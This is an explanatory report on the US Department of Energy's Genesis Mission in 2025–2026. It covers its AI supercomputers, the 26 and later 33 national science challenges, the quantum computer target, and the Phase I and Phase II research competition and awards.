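A model team starts with raw files and a scientific question. ModCon's software helps turn the files into a training set, and the team trains a model on one of the Department of Energy's supercomputers. The evaluation group supplies tests and public rankings so the team can see whether the new model beats the old method. The finished model goes through automated checks and into a catalog on the cloud, where another laboratory can access it. The department's *Transformational AI and Data* described this last step before the instructions for contributors were available.

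ModCon's members first met to work together on 8 and 9 December 2025, the two days before DOE announced the award, and aimed for a first set of results in March. Their $30 million budget is small for the task. If a laboratory scientist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, a modest assumption, it pays for 100 people for one year. By Stevens's 2024 estimate, that is enough for one of the 11 foundation models he had outlined. The 37 foundational awards and the laboratories' existing staff add to this, but probably not enough for all 11.

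A cheaper route is to start with a model that a company has already trained, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommended in its reply to DOE. *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* argues that reasoning and language models, trained further on scientific data, are the best base for scientific models. This would save much of the cost of training, but not of preparing the data. The foundation considered structural biology and materials science ready for such models. Both fields already have large public databases in standard formats, which most of DOE's archives lack.

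### Four new computers

DOE announced four new AI supercomputers in late October 2025, about a month before the order. AMD supplies the chips for the two at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia supplies those for the two at Argonne. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once and are used for most of the world's AI training.

| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | Planned start | Early December 2026 |
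|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | more than 4,000 AMD MI355X | early 2026 | running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | delivery in 2028, users in 2029 | planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | first half of 2026 | not known to be running |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | no date given | not known to be running |

Lux was behind schedule. In May 2026 Tourassi expected it to be working by July. In July it was still under construction, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. On 16 November it debuted in 14th place in the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. Even so, Oak Ridge got a large machine working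 within 13 months of announcing it, which is fast for a national laboratory.

Discovery will succeed Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion.

Solstice would be by far the largest of the four. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised that it would be the biggest AI supercomputer at any DOE laboratory. Oracle, the cloud company, is a partner in both Solstice and Equinox. In notes written after the announcement, Lockwood said it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would stand and what research it was for. Other reports answer only the question of the site, placing both machines at Argonne. Lockwood thought Equinox sounded like an early version of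 Solstice for researchers to use in the meantime. Argonne had expected Equinox by the middle of 2026, according to Verdict.

Solstice's 100,000 Blackwell chips would also need at least 100 megawatts of power before cooling, about as much as a small city, since each chip draws a kilowatt or more. Lux needs much less, about 5.6 megawatts for 4,000 chips that AMD rates at 1.4 kilowatts each.

### Leasing Lux

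Oak Ridge is leasing Lux rather than buying it, Tourassi told GovCIO. She called the arrangement "a true co-investment model". AMD invests in the machine, and Oak Ridge operates it and provides the building, power and cooling. The original announcement also gave Oracle's cloud service a role, according to *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) from OLCF, the facility that runs Oak Ridge's supercomputers. OLCF's description of the finished machine lists only AMD as a co-investor.

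The partners divide Lux's computing time. The machine supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to OLCF. A node is a server with eight GPUs. Half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission, equivalent to running 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, around the clock. The other half is for paid use. AMD takes some of it for development and testing, and offers some to other companies and public bodies. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, so ten contracts of that size would fill the paid half for a year.

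The main argument for leasing is speed. AI chips improve so quickly that a laboratory can spend years on a purchase and end up with an outdated machine. Wright told an audience in May 2026 that under the new partnerships "we don't go through a long process", and that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself. DOE also needs less money from Congress when a company shares the cost. In return, the company gets a place to test its newest designs, as Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer* pointed out.

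However, the long process that Wright wants to avoid includes competitive bidding, which is meant to stop the government from overpaying or favoring one supplier. Besides a customer, AMD gets space, power and expert operators at a national laboratory, and a machine on which to test its products. Scientists lose half of the hours, because the paid half of Lux is for proprietary work. DOE's computing centers traditionally give most of the time on their flagship machines to researchers who win it in open competition and publish the results. The deal could still be good for the public if AMD's share of the cost matches its share of the time, but outsiders cannot check this because OLCF gives the division of hours and not the rent.

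Under its security rules, Lux accepts export-controlled data but not yet protected health information, which rules out some medical research. OLCF plans to add support for health information.

### What 4 zettaflops means

The Department of Energy's figure of more than 4 zettaflops for its supercomputers counts "low precision FLOPs", according to a footnote in its *About the Genesis Mission*. A flop is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and it takes more work when the numbers have more digits.

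Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. Much AI work uses 8 bits or even 4. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, and in the usual format the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so pi is rounded to 3. Circuits for 4-bit numbers are far smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes a sixteenth of the memory of a 64-bit one. Lux's chips can in theory reach 40 exaflops (40 × 10^18 operations a second) with 4-bit numbers but 0.317 exaflops with 64-bit ones, a 126-fold difference.

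A neural network can tolerate the coarse numbers. Its answer depends on billions of them, so many of the rounding errors cancel out, and training can adjust for some of the rest. A simulation usually can't tolerate them, because it computes each moment from the one before, so errors can build up. Suppose a material starts at a temperature of 4 units and warms by 0.1 at every step. It should reach 6 after 20 steps, but in 4-bit arithmetic 4.1 rounds back to 4, so the simulated material never warms. Real programs rescale their numbers to avoid errors this crude, and there are techniques for getting accurate results from low-precision operations, but these techniques use up much of the extra speed.

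The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Lux reached 0.22 exaflops. In June 2026 the list was led by LineShine, a Chinese machine that reached 2.2 exaflops using 42 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). DOE's three exascale machines ranked next, so their combined total is at most 6.6 exaflops. DOE's figure of 4 zettaflops is at least 600 times that. The two numbers do not contradict each other, but comparing them directly would badly misrepresent how much simulation the department can do.

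The total also appears to include machines that scientists cannot yet use. Nvidia expects Equinox and Solstice to deliver a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. That is 20 petaflops a chip, which matches the company's best-case rating for 4-bit arithmetic. Lux makes up 1 percent of the 4 zettaflops, and Equinox and Solstice make up more than half if DOE counted both.

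Gil told the House committee that AI computing capacity, measured in flops, would be one test of the mission's success. Low-precision speed is a fair measure of the capacity to train and run AI models, but surrogate models learn from simulations, which must themselves be accurate. When El Capitan took first place in the Top500 in November 2024, the analyst Addison Snell said that DOE emphasized modeling and simulation, for which high-precision computing was "still paramount", according to insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024). Of the new machines, Discovery is the one designed to succeed DOE's exascale computers, with 64-bit arithmetic built into its chips, according to USA Automation's *AMD Powers the Next Chapter of American Science*. It will not be available to researchers until 2029.

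## The national challenges chosen in February 2026 and added later

The order asked the Department of Energy (DOE) for at least 20 research problems, and the department published 26 on 12 February 2026. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has a page on each, describing the problem, how AI might help, why DOE is suited to the work and what the country would gain.

| Field | Challenges |
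|---|---|
| Energy supply and use | nuclear power plants; fusion; the electric grid; underground oil, gas and heat; water for energy; buildings; data centers |
| Industry and materials | advanced manufacturing; biotechnology; critical minerals; microelectronics; materials designed for a chosen property |
| Physics, quantum science and research tools | particle and nuclear physics; quantum algorithms; quantum computers, sensors and networks; particle accelerators; automated laboratories |
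| Nuclear cleanup | treatment of about 90 million gallons of radioactive tank waste |
| Nuclear weapons and security | weapons materials; weapons design and production; experiments at weapons facilities; safety paperwork; old test records; emergency response; detection of secret weapons programs; tracing nuclear material to its source |

Eight of the challenges cover the six fields the order required. The other 18 come from the rest of DOE's work, and eight of those concern nuclear weapons and security. The list partly addresses Lockwood's complaint that the order downgraded basic science, because one challenge is to build an AI model that would learn from combined data from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys.

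### How DOE chose them

According to *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), the Department of Energy (DOE) selected challenges that could bring Americans measurable benefits and make progress through the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. These criteria are so broad that almost any large DOE project could meet them.

The Institute for Progress found that the challenges came largely from research the national laboratories were already doing. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists ten projects already under way, including ones on reactor design, the grid and fusion. Drawing on existing work gave the mission experienced teams from the start, but it also means that the choice of challenges reflects the laboratories' existing interests as much as where AI would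 help most.

Gil described a more specific test when he visited Brookhaven National Laboratory six days before the list came out. He said that some problems lack suitable data and others need AI methods that do not exist yet (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). A well-suited problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data.

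Suppose the battery chemist's model has an average error of 20 percent after training on 1,000 measurements, 14 percent after 4,000 and 10 percent after 16,000. The chemist can expect an error of about 7 percent after 64,000, and decide whether the extra measurements are worth their cost. If the error had stayed at 14 percent, more data of the same kind would probably be a waste. Gil thought that Brookhaven's model of nuclear and particle physics passed this test. Researchers there had 300 petabytes of data from one particle collider, and few other fields have an archive that large.

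DOE promised measurable benefits, but only a few of the 26 challenges have numerical targets, and none of those targets has both a baseline and a deadline. Some of the numbers also differ between the list and the announcement published the same day. The target for improving the cost and reliability of electricity is "at least 10%" in the list but "up to 10 percent" in the announcement. The time for new materials to reach the market is "months to a few years" in the list but just months in the announcement.

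### Nuclear plants

The nuclear challenge has the clearest targets of the three examples discussed here. DOE wants to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. According to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the department argues that reactors have historically been slow to develop and expensive, and that demand for power is growing, including from AI data centers.

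AI would be used at every stage. Surrogate models would let engineers compare many more designs, and agents would prepare engineering and licensing documents. Once a reactor was running, operators would interpret its behavior with the help of a *digital twin*, a computer model kept up to date with readings from the real equipment. The main project is Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's targets for it are to speed up design and licensing tenfold and manufacturing threefold.

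Whether that would halve the total time depends on how long construction takes. Suppose a plant takes 12 years: four for design and licensing, two for manufacturing the parts and six for construction, one after another. If Prometheus met both targets, the first six years would shrink to about 13 months. Construction would still take six years, so the project would take about seven, making it 1.7 times as fast. To reach DOE's target, construction would also have to be about a year shorter.

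Construction has been the slow part of recent American reactor projects. The country's two newest large reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. AI can help schedule deliveries and find conflicts between drawings before crews pour concrete, but it can't make the concrete set faster or replace the welders.

AI also can't do part of the licensing, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to decide whether each reactor is safe enough. AI can speed up the application. In April 2026, Nuclear News reported a Department of Energy (DOE) demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated one chapter of an application. But if applications arrive faster than the commission's staff can check them, the delay moves from the company to the regulator. A July version of the challenge, in the DOE's *Genesis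 Mission*, adds a partnership with the commission, which could help if the reviewers also get better tools.

The cost target covers only operation. Most of the cost of electricity from a new reactor comes from building the plant and paying interest on construction loans. If operation accounts for 30 percent of the total cost, halving operating costs reduces the total by 15 percent.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, in a plasma (an electrically charged gas) hotter than 100 million degrees. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet. DOE wants the first ones to arrive sooner, but the challenge sets no date, price or other numerical target.

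DOE says the bottleneck in fusion is that engineers cannot solve the main problems separately. Nuclear News lists six areas from the department's fusion roadmap: structural materials, the parts that face the plasma, ways of confining the plasma, the fuel cycle, blankets, and the engineering of the whole plant. A blanket is a layer around the plasma that captures neutrons, turns their energy into heat and produces tritium, the scarcer of the two fuels. A thicker blanket can make more tritium, but it pushes the magnets farther from the plasma, which makes the plasma harder to confine.

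DOE's answer is a shared software system called the AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform, which would combine existing simulation programs with surrogates, foundation models and digital twins. An engineer could then thicken the blanket in one model and see the effects on the fuel supply, the magnets and the plasma, instead of passing files among specialist teams.

Plasma control is probably the part of this work best suited to AI. Experimental reactors can run many short pulses in a day, so a control model can use the results of one pulse to adjust the next. Wall materials are far less suited, because neutrons damage them over years and no existing facility can expose samples to fusion neutrons at the intensity expected in a power plant. Models can extrapolate from data from fission reactors and particle accelerators, but a company would take a large risk by building a plant on that evidence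 alone. DOE's plan therefore also relies on irradiation facilities and on test stands for blankets and tritium. AI could help researchers choose which materials to test in them, but it can't replace the years of exposure.

### Critical minerals

The minerals challenge is meant to make the United States less dependent on foreign supplies, again with no target figure or date. Domestic production is slow and expensive partly because companies have to find a deposit, extract the ore, separate the mineral they want and refine it, and each source has a different composition.

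DOE wants one AI system that connects geological data with models of processing, costs and markets. Before spending much on a deposit, a company could use the system to estimate whether the mineral would be worth refining. The system would also search for substitute materials that need less of a scarce mineral, or none of it.

Separation chemistry suits the closed loop well. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, AI agents plan experiments in which a chemical turns one dissolved metal solid while the others stay in solution. The Department of Energy says this approach has recovered samarium and other rare earth metals from magnets, and magnesium from "produced water", the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. Lawrence Livermore is instead working on AI-designed proteins that bind to one metal but not to similar ones.

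AI helps a new mine much less. It can suggest where to drill, but a crew still has to drill to confirm what is underground. The owner then needs permits and time to build the mine, and often a refinery too. If a foreign producer lowers its prices in the meantime, the mine may lose money even if the AI was right about the ore. Recycling avoids most of these delays, but how much metal it can supply depends on how many old magnets people collect.

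### Which challenges to keep

In July 2026 the Institute for Progress urged DOE to cut the 26 challenges to a handful and proposed two tests for choosing them. First, DOE should be able to define a quantifiable outcome, such as how much cheaper electricity or nuclear cleanup will become. Second, the federal government should add something that companies do not. The institute's examples were basic science, classified research and problems of national coordination such as the grid.

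By the same reasoning, it warned DOE against concentrating on general AI tools for science, which companies and universities are already developing quickly. It also advised the department to be selective about automated laboratories, because start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised large sums to build them.

These tests help decide which problems deserve federal money, but not which ones suit AI. The institute did not sort the challenges by how well they suit AI, although it noted that some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs. Gil's scaling test also concerns data. The speed of feedback matters too, because a model can learn little from experiments that take ten years each. The table applies these considerations to the three examples.

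| | Nuclear plants | Fusion | Critical minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable target | twice as fast, operating costs halved | none | none |
| Federal contribution | test reactors and decades of operating data | large experiments and materials testing | mineral data and laboratory chemistry; companies run the mines |
| Data | good for design and operation, thin for construction | good for plasmas, thin for wall materials | good where laboratories can run many trials, uneven for deposits |
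| Feedback | fast in simulations, slow on building sites | fast for plasma control, years for materials | fast for separation, years for mines |

Nuclear power is the only one of the three with a quantifiable target, and the institute praised it for that. But the target includes construction, which AI affects least. Fusion and minerals have no targets, although both include work that suits AI very well. Choosing whole challenges is therefore too broad an approach. DOE could set a goal for each part that has good data and feedback, such as the cost of separating a kilogram of samarium, and judge the mine or power plant separately.

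DOE had reasons for a longer list. Gil expected the platform to eventually affect every scientist, engineer and technician working with the department, which is easier if the problems come from every field. He also wanted to give more computing power, data and expertise to models that improve with scale. That approach lets DOE start with many problems and narrow them down after seeing results, whereas the institute wanted it to choose sooner.

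The department also picked some problems partly because they are too hard for current AI. Its underground energy challenge calls for AI that can reason about rock nobody can observe directly, an ability that would be useful in many other fields. DOE hopes that work on predicting chaotic particle beams will also lead to new AI capabilities. Choosing problems this way is sensible for research, but it makes quick, measurable benefits less likely.

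The institute's strongest argument for a shorter list is cost. It pointed to the Janelia Research Campus, a private laboratory with a budget of about $100 million a year, which is shifting all its work to using AI to understand the brain of one species of tiny, transparent fish. DOE's research competition opened with $293 million for 21 topics, or about $14 million each. The work is not directly comparable, and DOE's teams can use machines and data the department already has, but $14 million is a small sum for a problem as large as fusion.

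Because each laboratory has its own specialties, a shorter list would also leave some laboratories out, and members of Congress might oppose a program that excluded the one in their state. The institute proposed letting every laboratory compete for the remaining challenges.

### The list grows to 33

The White House instead expanded the list on 22 July 2026, announcing challenges that involved more than 15 agencies and brought the total to 33. The order's timetable had called for an expanded list by late February. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told reporters that the expansion had been in development for months, according to FedScoop.

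Comparing the two lists shows that 23 of the 33 challenges continue ones from February, some with new names or a wider scope. The buildings challenge, for example, now also covers roads, bridges, ports and runways. The other ten are new:

- the causes of chronic disease
- drug discovery and clinical testing
- childhood cancer
- the health of veterans
- predicting how living systems behave, which takes over some of the basic biology in February's biotechnology challenge
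- discoveries in NASA's archive of space data
- detecting biological threats and tracing their origin
- designing weapon components, conventional and nuclear
- verifying what software does
- operating in space, including a Moon base

Two of the February challenges, digitizing old nuclear records and speeding up safety paperwork at weapons facilities, no longer have their own entries. DOE also merged its challenges on weapons experiments and weapons production. The merged challenge still includes AI that uses historical information about the stockpile, so some of the work on old records may continue there.

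Even the list of 33 omits a challenge on natural resources that the White House announced, led by the Interior Department. In *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*, the department offers data on water, minerals, underground energy and living things for training and checking models. Science Societies, which covers research policy for agricultural scientists, reported that the Agriculture Department was also planning a challenge.

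The drug challenge has the most complete target on either list. Developing a drug can take over a decade, and the Department of Energy's list sets a goal of halving that time within ten years and doubling the number of new drug treatments. AI could find candidates faster and rule out some that would fail later. But patients in a clinical trial must take the drug long enough for doctors to see whether it works. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and seven of those years are spent on trials, even instant discovery would not halve the total. Finding new uses for existing drugs is more promising because doctors already know a good deal about the drugs' safety.

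The other health challenges differ mainly in their data. The Department of Veterans Affairs has worked with DOE since 2016, and copies of its medical records and genetic data are already in a secure system at Oak Ridge. Researchers there have trained AI models on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical text. Childhood cancer is much harder because the roughly 15,000 American children diagnosed each year have hundreds of distinct diseases, so the average disease has few patients. The plan is to use *federated learning*, in which a model trains at each hospital in turn or in parallel and the patient records stay where they are. This gives researchers access to more cases, but very rare diseases will still have few.

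In the chronic disease challenge, researchers want to link health records with data on chemicals in the environment to find out what makes children ill. Such records can show that exposed children are ill more often. But to show that a chemical is the cause, researchers must rule out other differences between the families, such as income or diet, and using a larger model does not do that by itself. The plan includes laboratory tests of common chemicals, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

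Of the ten additions, software verification may suit AI best. Government agencies depend on old or purchased programs whose behavior nobody fully understands. An AI agent can take such a program apart, propose what it does and check the answer with mathematical tools, all on a computer. The list cites experts who think better tools could improve this work by a factor of 10 to 100 but would take decades to build by traditional methods. DOE expects AI to cut the building time to years.

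The July revision also removed safeguards from DOE's descriptions of two security challenges. In February, the plan for nuclear emergencies included "rigorous red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and steps requiring human approval. The July text omits both and adds AI agents for semi-autonomous drones and robots. The description of the challenge on detecting secret weapons programs no longer mentions red-teaming either. DOE may still require these safeguards, since the descriptions are summaries of research aims. The merged weapons challenge does specify human supervision and leaves the most serious technical judgments to weapons professionals.

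The Department of Energy (DOE) says it revised its public page on the challenges on 11 September. By 19 November the page matched individual projects to challenges, still using the challenge titles from July. It also referred to AI as "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is the administration's new name for AI in general and does not mean a system that surpasses humans at everything.

### A quantum computer by 2028

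The February list had two quantum challenges, but neither set a target for a working machine. DOE later added such a target through the Quantum Genesis program. Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026) reports that the goal is a fault-tolerant computer with 150 to 250 logical qubits by 2028.

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Physical qubits are fragile, so long calculations run into errors. If each operation has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a calculation with 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error, and one with 10,000 operations has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one *logical qubit*, which can detect and correct errors as they occur. A computer is fault-tolerant if it can keep correcting errors throughout a calculation, even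 when the correcting operations are imperfect.

The target is in the low hundreds of qubits because ordinary computers struggle to simulate even 50 perfect ones. Describing the state of 50 qubits exactly can take 2^50 numbers, or about 18 petabytes of memory, and each additional qubit doubles that. At 150 qubits, no conceivable computer could store all those numbers. But ordinary computers can take shortcuts on many problems, so a machine of this size would still have to outperform them on something scientists need. DOE has named chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics as the main uses.

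In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Ushering the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, that made such a computer a presidential goal. The order directed Wright to publish the technical specifications by late September, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics's policy news service. It also required scientific uses "on a path towards economically significant applications". DOE had already asked in May which companies could supply a scientifically relevant machine by 2028, according to Quantum Computing Report.

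The competition to build the quantum computer opened on 17 September, and headlines collected by the Department of Energy (DOE) put the effort at $215 million. Companies have to reach a series of milestones on the way to the full machine. Quantum Genesis also includes a new facility where American scientists could use quantum computers. Another part of the program is work on scientific applications, which would guide how DOE evaluates the machines.

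Unlike most of the national challenges, this goal has a number and a date, and the Institute for Progress cited it as an example of how DOE could frame the rest. But the institute pointed out that quantum computing, which people often confuse with AI, is a separate field with few practical uses so far. AI can help tune the hardware and correct errors. One project at Brookhaven aims to cut the calibration of a quantum sensor from hours to minutes. The companies still have to build enough reliable physical qubits. If each logical qubit needed 500 physical qubits, a machine with 200 logical qubits would need 100,000.

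## The research competition, March to October 2026

On 17 March 2026, nearly five weeks after publishing its list of national challenges, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited research teams to compete for $293.76 million to work on them. The call for applications covers 21 topics, 17 from that list and four on needs of the platform itself. According to Mississippi State University, the topics split into about 99 narrower focus areas, such as tritium processing for fusion plants or the cooling of data centers. DOE took the money from funds Congress had already approved for the current and earlier years, which raised the question of what the money would otherwise have paid for.

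### A small award, then a large one

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | nine months | three years |
| Purpose | test whether AI gives a measurable advantage on one problem | develop an approach that has shown such an advantage |
| Required partners | two of three groups: national laboratories and user facilities; companies; universities, nonprofits and others | at least one national laboratory or user facility and one company |

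The Phase II range of $6 million to $15 million comes from a rule that Phase II teams should spend money three to five times as fast as Phase I teams. A Phase I award of $500,000 for nine months is about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. A Phase I award of $750,000 is $1 million a year, and five times that is $15 million over three years.

A Phase I team has to build a working research process that uses AI and measure what DOE calls its "AI advantage". For example, the battery chemist could use a model to choose 200 electrolytes for the robot to make, while an experienced colleague chooses another 200 in the usual way. If 12 of the model's choices still conduct at −40 °C and only four of the colleague's do, the chemist has evidence of a threefold advantage.

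DOE accepts several other kinds of evidence, including faster experiments and proof that a model improves with more data, which was Gil's test for a good challenge. Teams may also propose their own measures. This flexibility is hard to avoid with 99 focus areas, but it lets teams choose the measure they expect to do best on and makes the results hard to compare. DOE will have to decide, for example, whether a microscope that works five times faster deserves more money than a somewhat better prediction of crop growth.

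Six months into a Phase I project, the Department of Energy (DOE) decides whether the team may compete for a larger Phase II award. Only "a small fraction" will win one, and the other projects will end, according to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). Teams that believed they had already proved their approach could skip Phase I and apply directly for Phase II.

### Who could apply

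Any American university, company or national laboratory could lead a team, and so could most nonprofits. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join a team but not lead one. If a team wanted to pay a foreign partner, DOE advised it to show that no American partner had the same abilities. Researchers did not have to be American citizens. Each institution could lead only one application per focus area, and each researcher could lead only one in total.

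The partnership rules applied the mission's premise that laboratories, companies and universities should work together. For instance, two national laboratories could not apply on their own. A partner did not need to receive DOE money but had to contribute ideas to the research. Nuclear energy teams also needed a member from the nuclear sector who could supply real operating data, because a model of a power plant would be hard to check without it.

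Companies had to pay at least 20 percent of their own research costs and half the cost of any demonstration. DOE also expected the companies on a team to receive together no more than about 20 percent of the project's budget, which is $150,000 of the largest Phase I award. That is little money for a large technology company, so the main attractions were probably the laboratories' data and expertise.

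DOE chose to pay the winners outside the national laboratories through "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts that avoid many of the usual rules for federal grants and purchases. It prepared two standard versions with non-negotiable terms. One reimburses costs, much as a grant does, and the other pays only when a team reaches an agreed milestone.

### How DOE judged the applications

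Reviewers from inside and outside the government assessed each application on these criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. scientific or technical merit and impact, including how well the work would achieve an AI advantage
2. the methods and whether they were feasible
3. the team, its resources and its management
4. commercial potential, for applied technology only
5. the budget and value for money

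A good score did not guarantee selection, because the official who made the final decision could also consider DOE's priorities, the balance among its programs, a team's record on current awards and its commitment to sharing results. DOE separately checked applicants for undue influence by foreign governments and allowed no appeal against the outcome.

Applicants could use AI to help write their applications but had to disclose it, unless they used it only to edit their own draft. DOE warned that submitting a machine-written project description might count as research misconduct.

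### Six weeks to form a team

Phase I applications were due on 28 April, 42 days after the call opened. DOE told organizations new to the federal registration system to allow at least four weeks to sign up. A start-up new to the system therefore had about two weeks to notice the call and begin registering, while also looking for a partner. Universities and laboratories with existing accounts and collaborators had an advantage. The Consortium, the mission's membership body for companies and universities, offered to introduce potential partners, including non-members.

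Teams also had to choose between two ways of applying together. In a collaborative application, each institution submits its own copy of the proposal. With subawards, the lead institution applies for the whole team and passes money to its partners. DOE allowed both but "strongly" encouraged collaborative applications, although it also said it planned to sign a single agreement with each team's leader.

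DOE published answers to applicants' questions, many of which concerned the limits on who could lead an application. One applicant asked whether a researcher on a university's payroll could lead the university's application if a national laboratory reimbursed nine months of the salary. DOE said no, because the laboratory was paying most of the salary. Others asked whether particular ideas fit a focus area. To be fair to everyone, DOE refused to advise individual applicants and directed them to public webinars.

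The call also left Phase I teams little time to produce results before the Phase II application deadline of 17 December 2026. DOE had hoped work would start on 1 July, but it did not announce the first selections until 22 July, so even a team that began that day would have less than five months to produce results for its application. DOE allows teams to postpone their six-month review by up to three months if they need to finish experiments.

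### More than 5,000 applications

Wright said at a Washington summit on 22 July that DOE had received more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. DOE called it the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history. DOE selected 278 projects that day, at most 5.6 percent of the applications. By comparison, the National Science Foundation has typically funded about a quarter of the proposals it receives.

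The success rate per project may have been somewhat higher, because a collaborative team could submit several copies of one proposal. If DOE counted every copy and half of the projects were submitted twice, the 5,000 applications represent about 3,300 projects and the success rate is about 8 percent.

Wright took the number of good proposals as evidence that "America's innovation pipeline is strong". It also means that scientists spent a lot of time on applications that failed. If each application took one person three weeks, together they would have taken about 300 years of work, roughly half the work that all the Phase I awards can pay for at $300,000 per scientist per year. Some of that effort may still be useful, since DOE plans a second competition with updated topics in fiscal year 2027.

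### The July selections

Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are much more prominent as partners, and the 342 institutions taking part include 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of the 17 national laboratories. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads seven projects and contributes to another 30, according to its *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which includes later additions.

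All but one of the July projects were in Phase I, according to a report in *Science* that Agarwal quotes in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*. In one project, a Carnegie Mellon team is developing software to connect automated laboratories that use different equipment. In another, Northwestern University researchers are looking for materials that can separate lithium isotopes, which fusion plants will need to make fuel. A University of Utah team is combining AI with experiments in a cloud chamber to study how clouds produce rain.

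The exception was Prometheus, Idaho National Laboratory's nuclear power project. It is to receive $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), which is four times the advertised maximum for Phase II. DOE did not explain the difference in its announcement.

DOE had not yet guaranteed funding for any of the 278 projects it selected in July. It warned at the end of its announcement that it still had to negotiate with the applicants and could withdraw a selection for any reason. UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding* nevertheless described the projects as funded, and DOE itself called them awards. Winning teams would also get access to the mission's platform, including companies' AI models and DOE's supercomputers, which may be worth more to some teams than the money.

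### The October awards

On 8 October DOE announced 12 more Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six more Phase I projects. The Phase II awards average $13.25 million, near the top of the advertised range. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, puts the first-year total at 297 projects. July's 278 projects plus these 18 make 296, and DOE's published counts do not account for the extra one.

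The 12 Phase II winners must have applied directly for the larger awards, because the first Phase I teams had been selected only 11 weeks earlier. Gil said the winners had "already demonstrated what is possible", but they had not done so in Phase I. DOE has therefore not yet used the competition's main safeguard, which is to test many ideas cheaply before spending heavily on a few.

Most of the money is nevertheless going to the larger Phase II projects. The 13 projects in Phase II, including Prometheus, are to receive $219 million. The 283 in Phase I will share between $142 million and $212 million, depending on the size of each award. By number, most of the first year's awards are in Phase I, as DOE had predicted.

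Together these awards come to between $361 million and $431 million, well above the $293.76 million in the call. The money in the call would be enough if DOE pays for Phase II one year at a time. The first year of the 13 large projects would then cost about $73 million, and adding Phase I would bring the total to between $215 million and $285 million. DOE told applicants that funding for later years would depend on Congress. The remaining Phase II money, about $146 million, would need new appropriations, as would any Phase II awards to successful Phase I teams. If one in ten Phase I teams won $13 million each, that would add about $370 million over three years.

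### A digital twin for SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads a Phase II project to build a digital twin of SPARC, an experimental fusion device the company is building in Massachusetts. The twin will simulate SPARC and help optimize its operation. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine plasma, and the company designed it to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma.

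A tokamak runs in short pulses. Before each pulse, operators choose the magnet currents, the amount of fuel and the heating power. A twin could test thousands of these plans and rule out those likely to cause a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine. Detailed simulations of plasma turbulence are far too slow for this, so the twin needs surrogate models. After the pulse, the twin compares its predictions with the measurements and corrects itself before the next one. The call also included fusion twins that exchange data with the machine during a pulse, which requires results within a fraction of a second.

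The main difficulty is that a new machine has no operating data. The twin has to start from simulations and data from older tokamaks, although SPARC should reach conditions that none of those tokamaks has reached. DOE is supporting related work in Phase I. CATALYST, one of the projects led by MIT, studies how to apply what models learn in simulations to real experiments.

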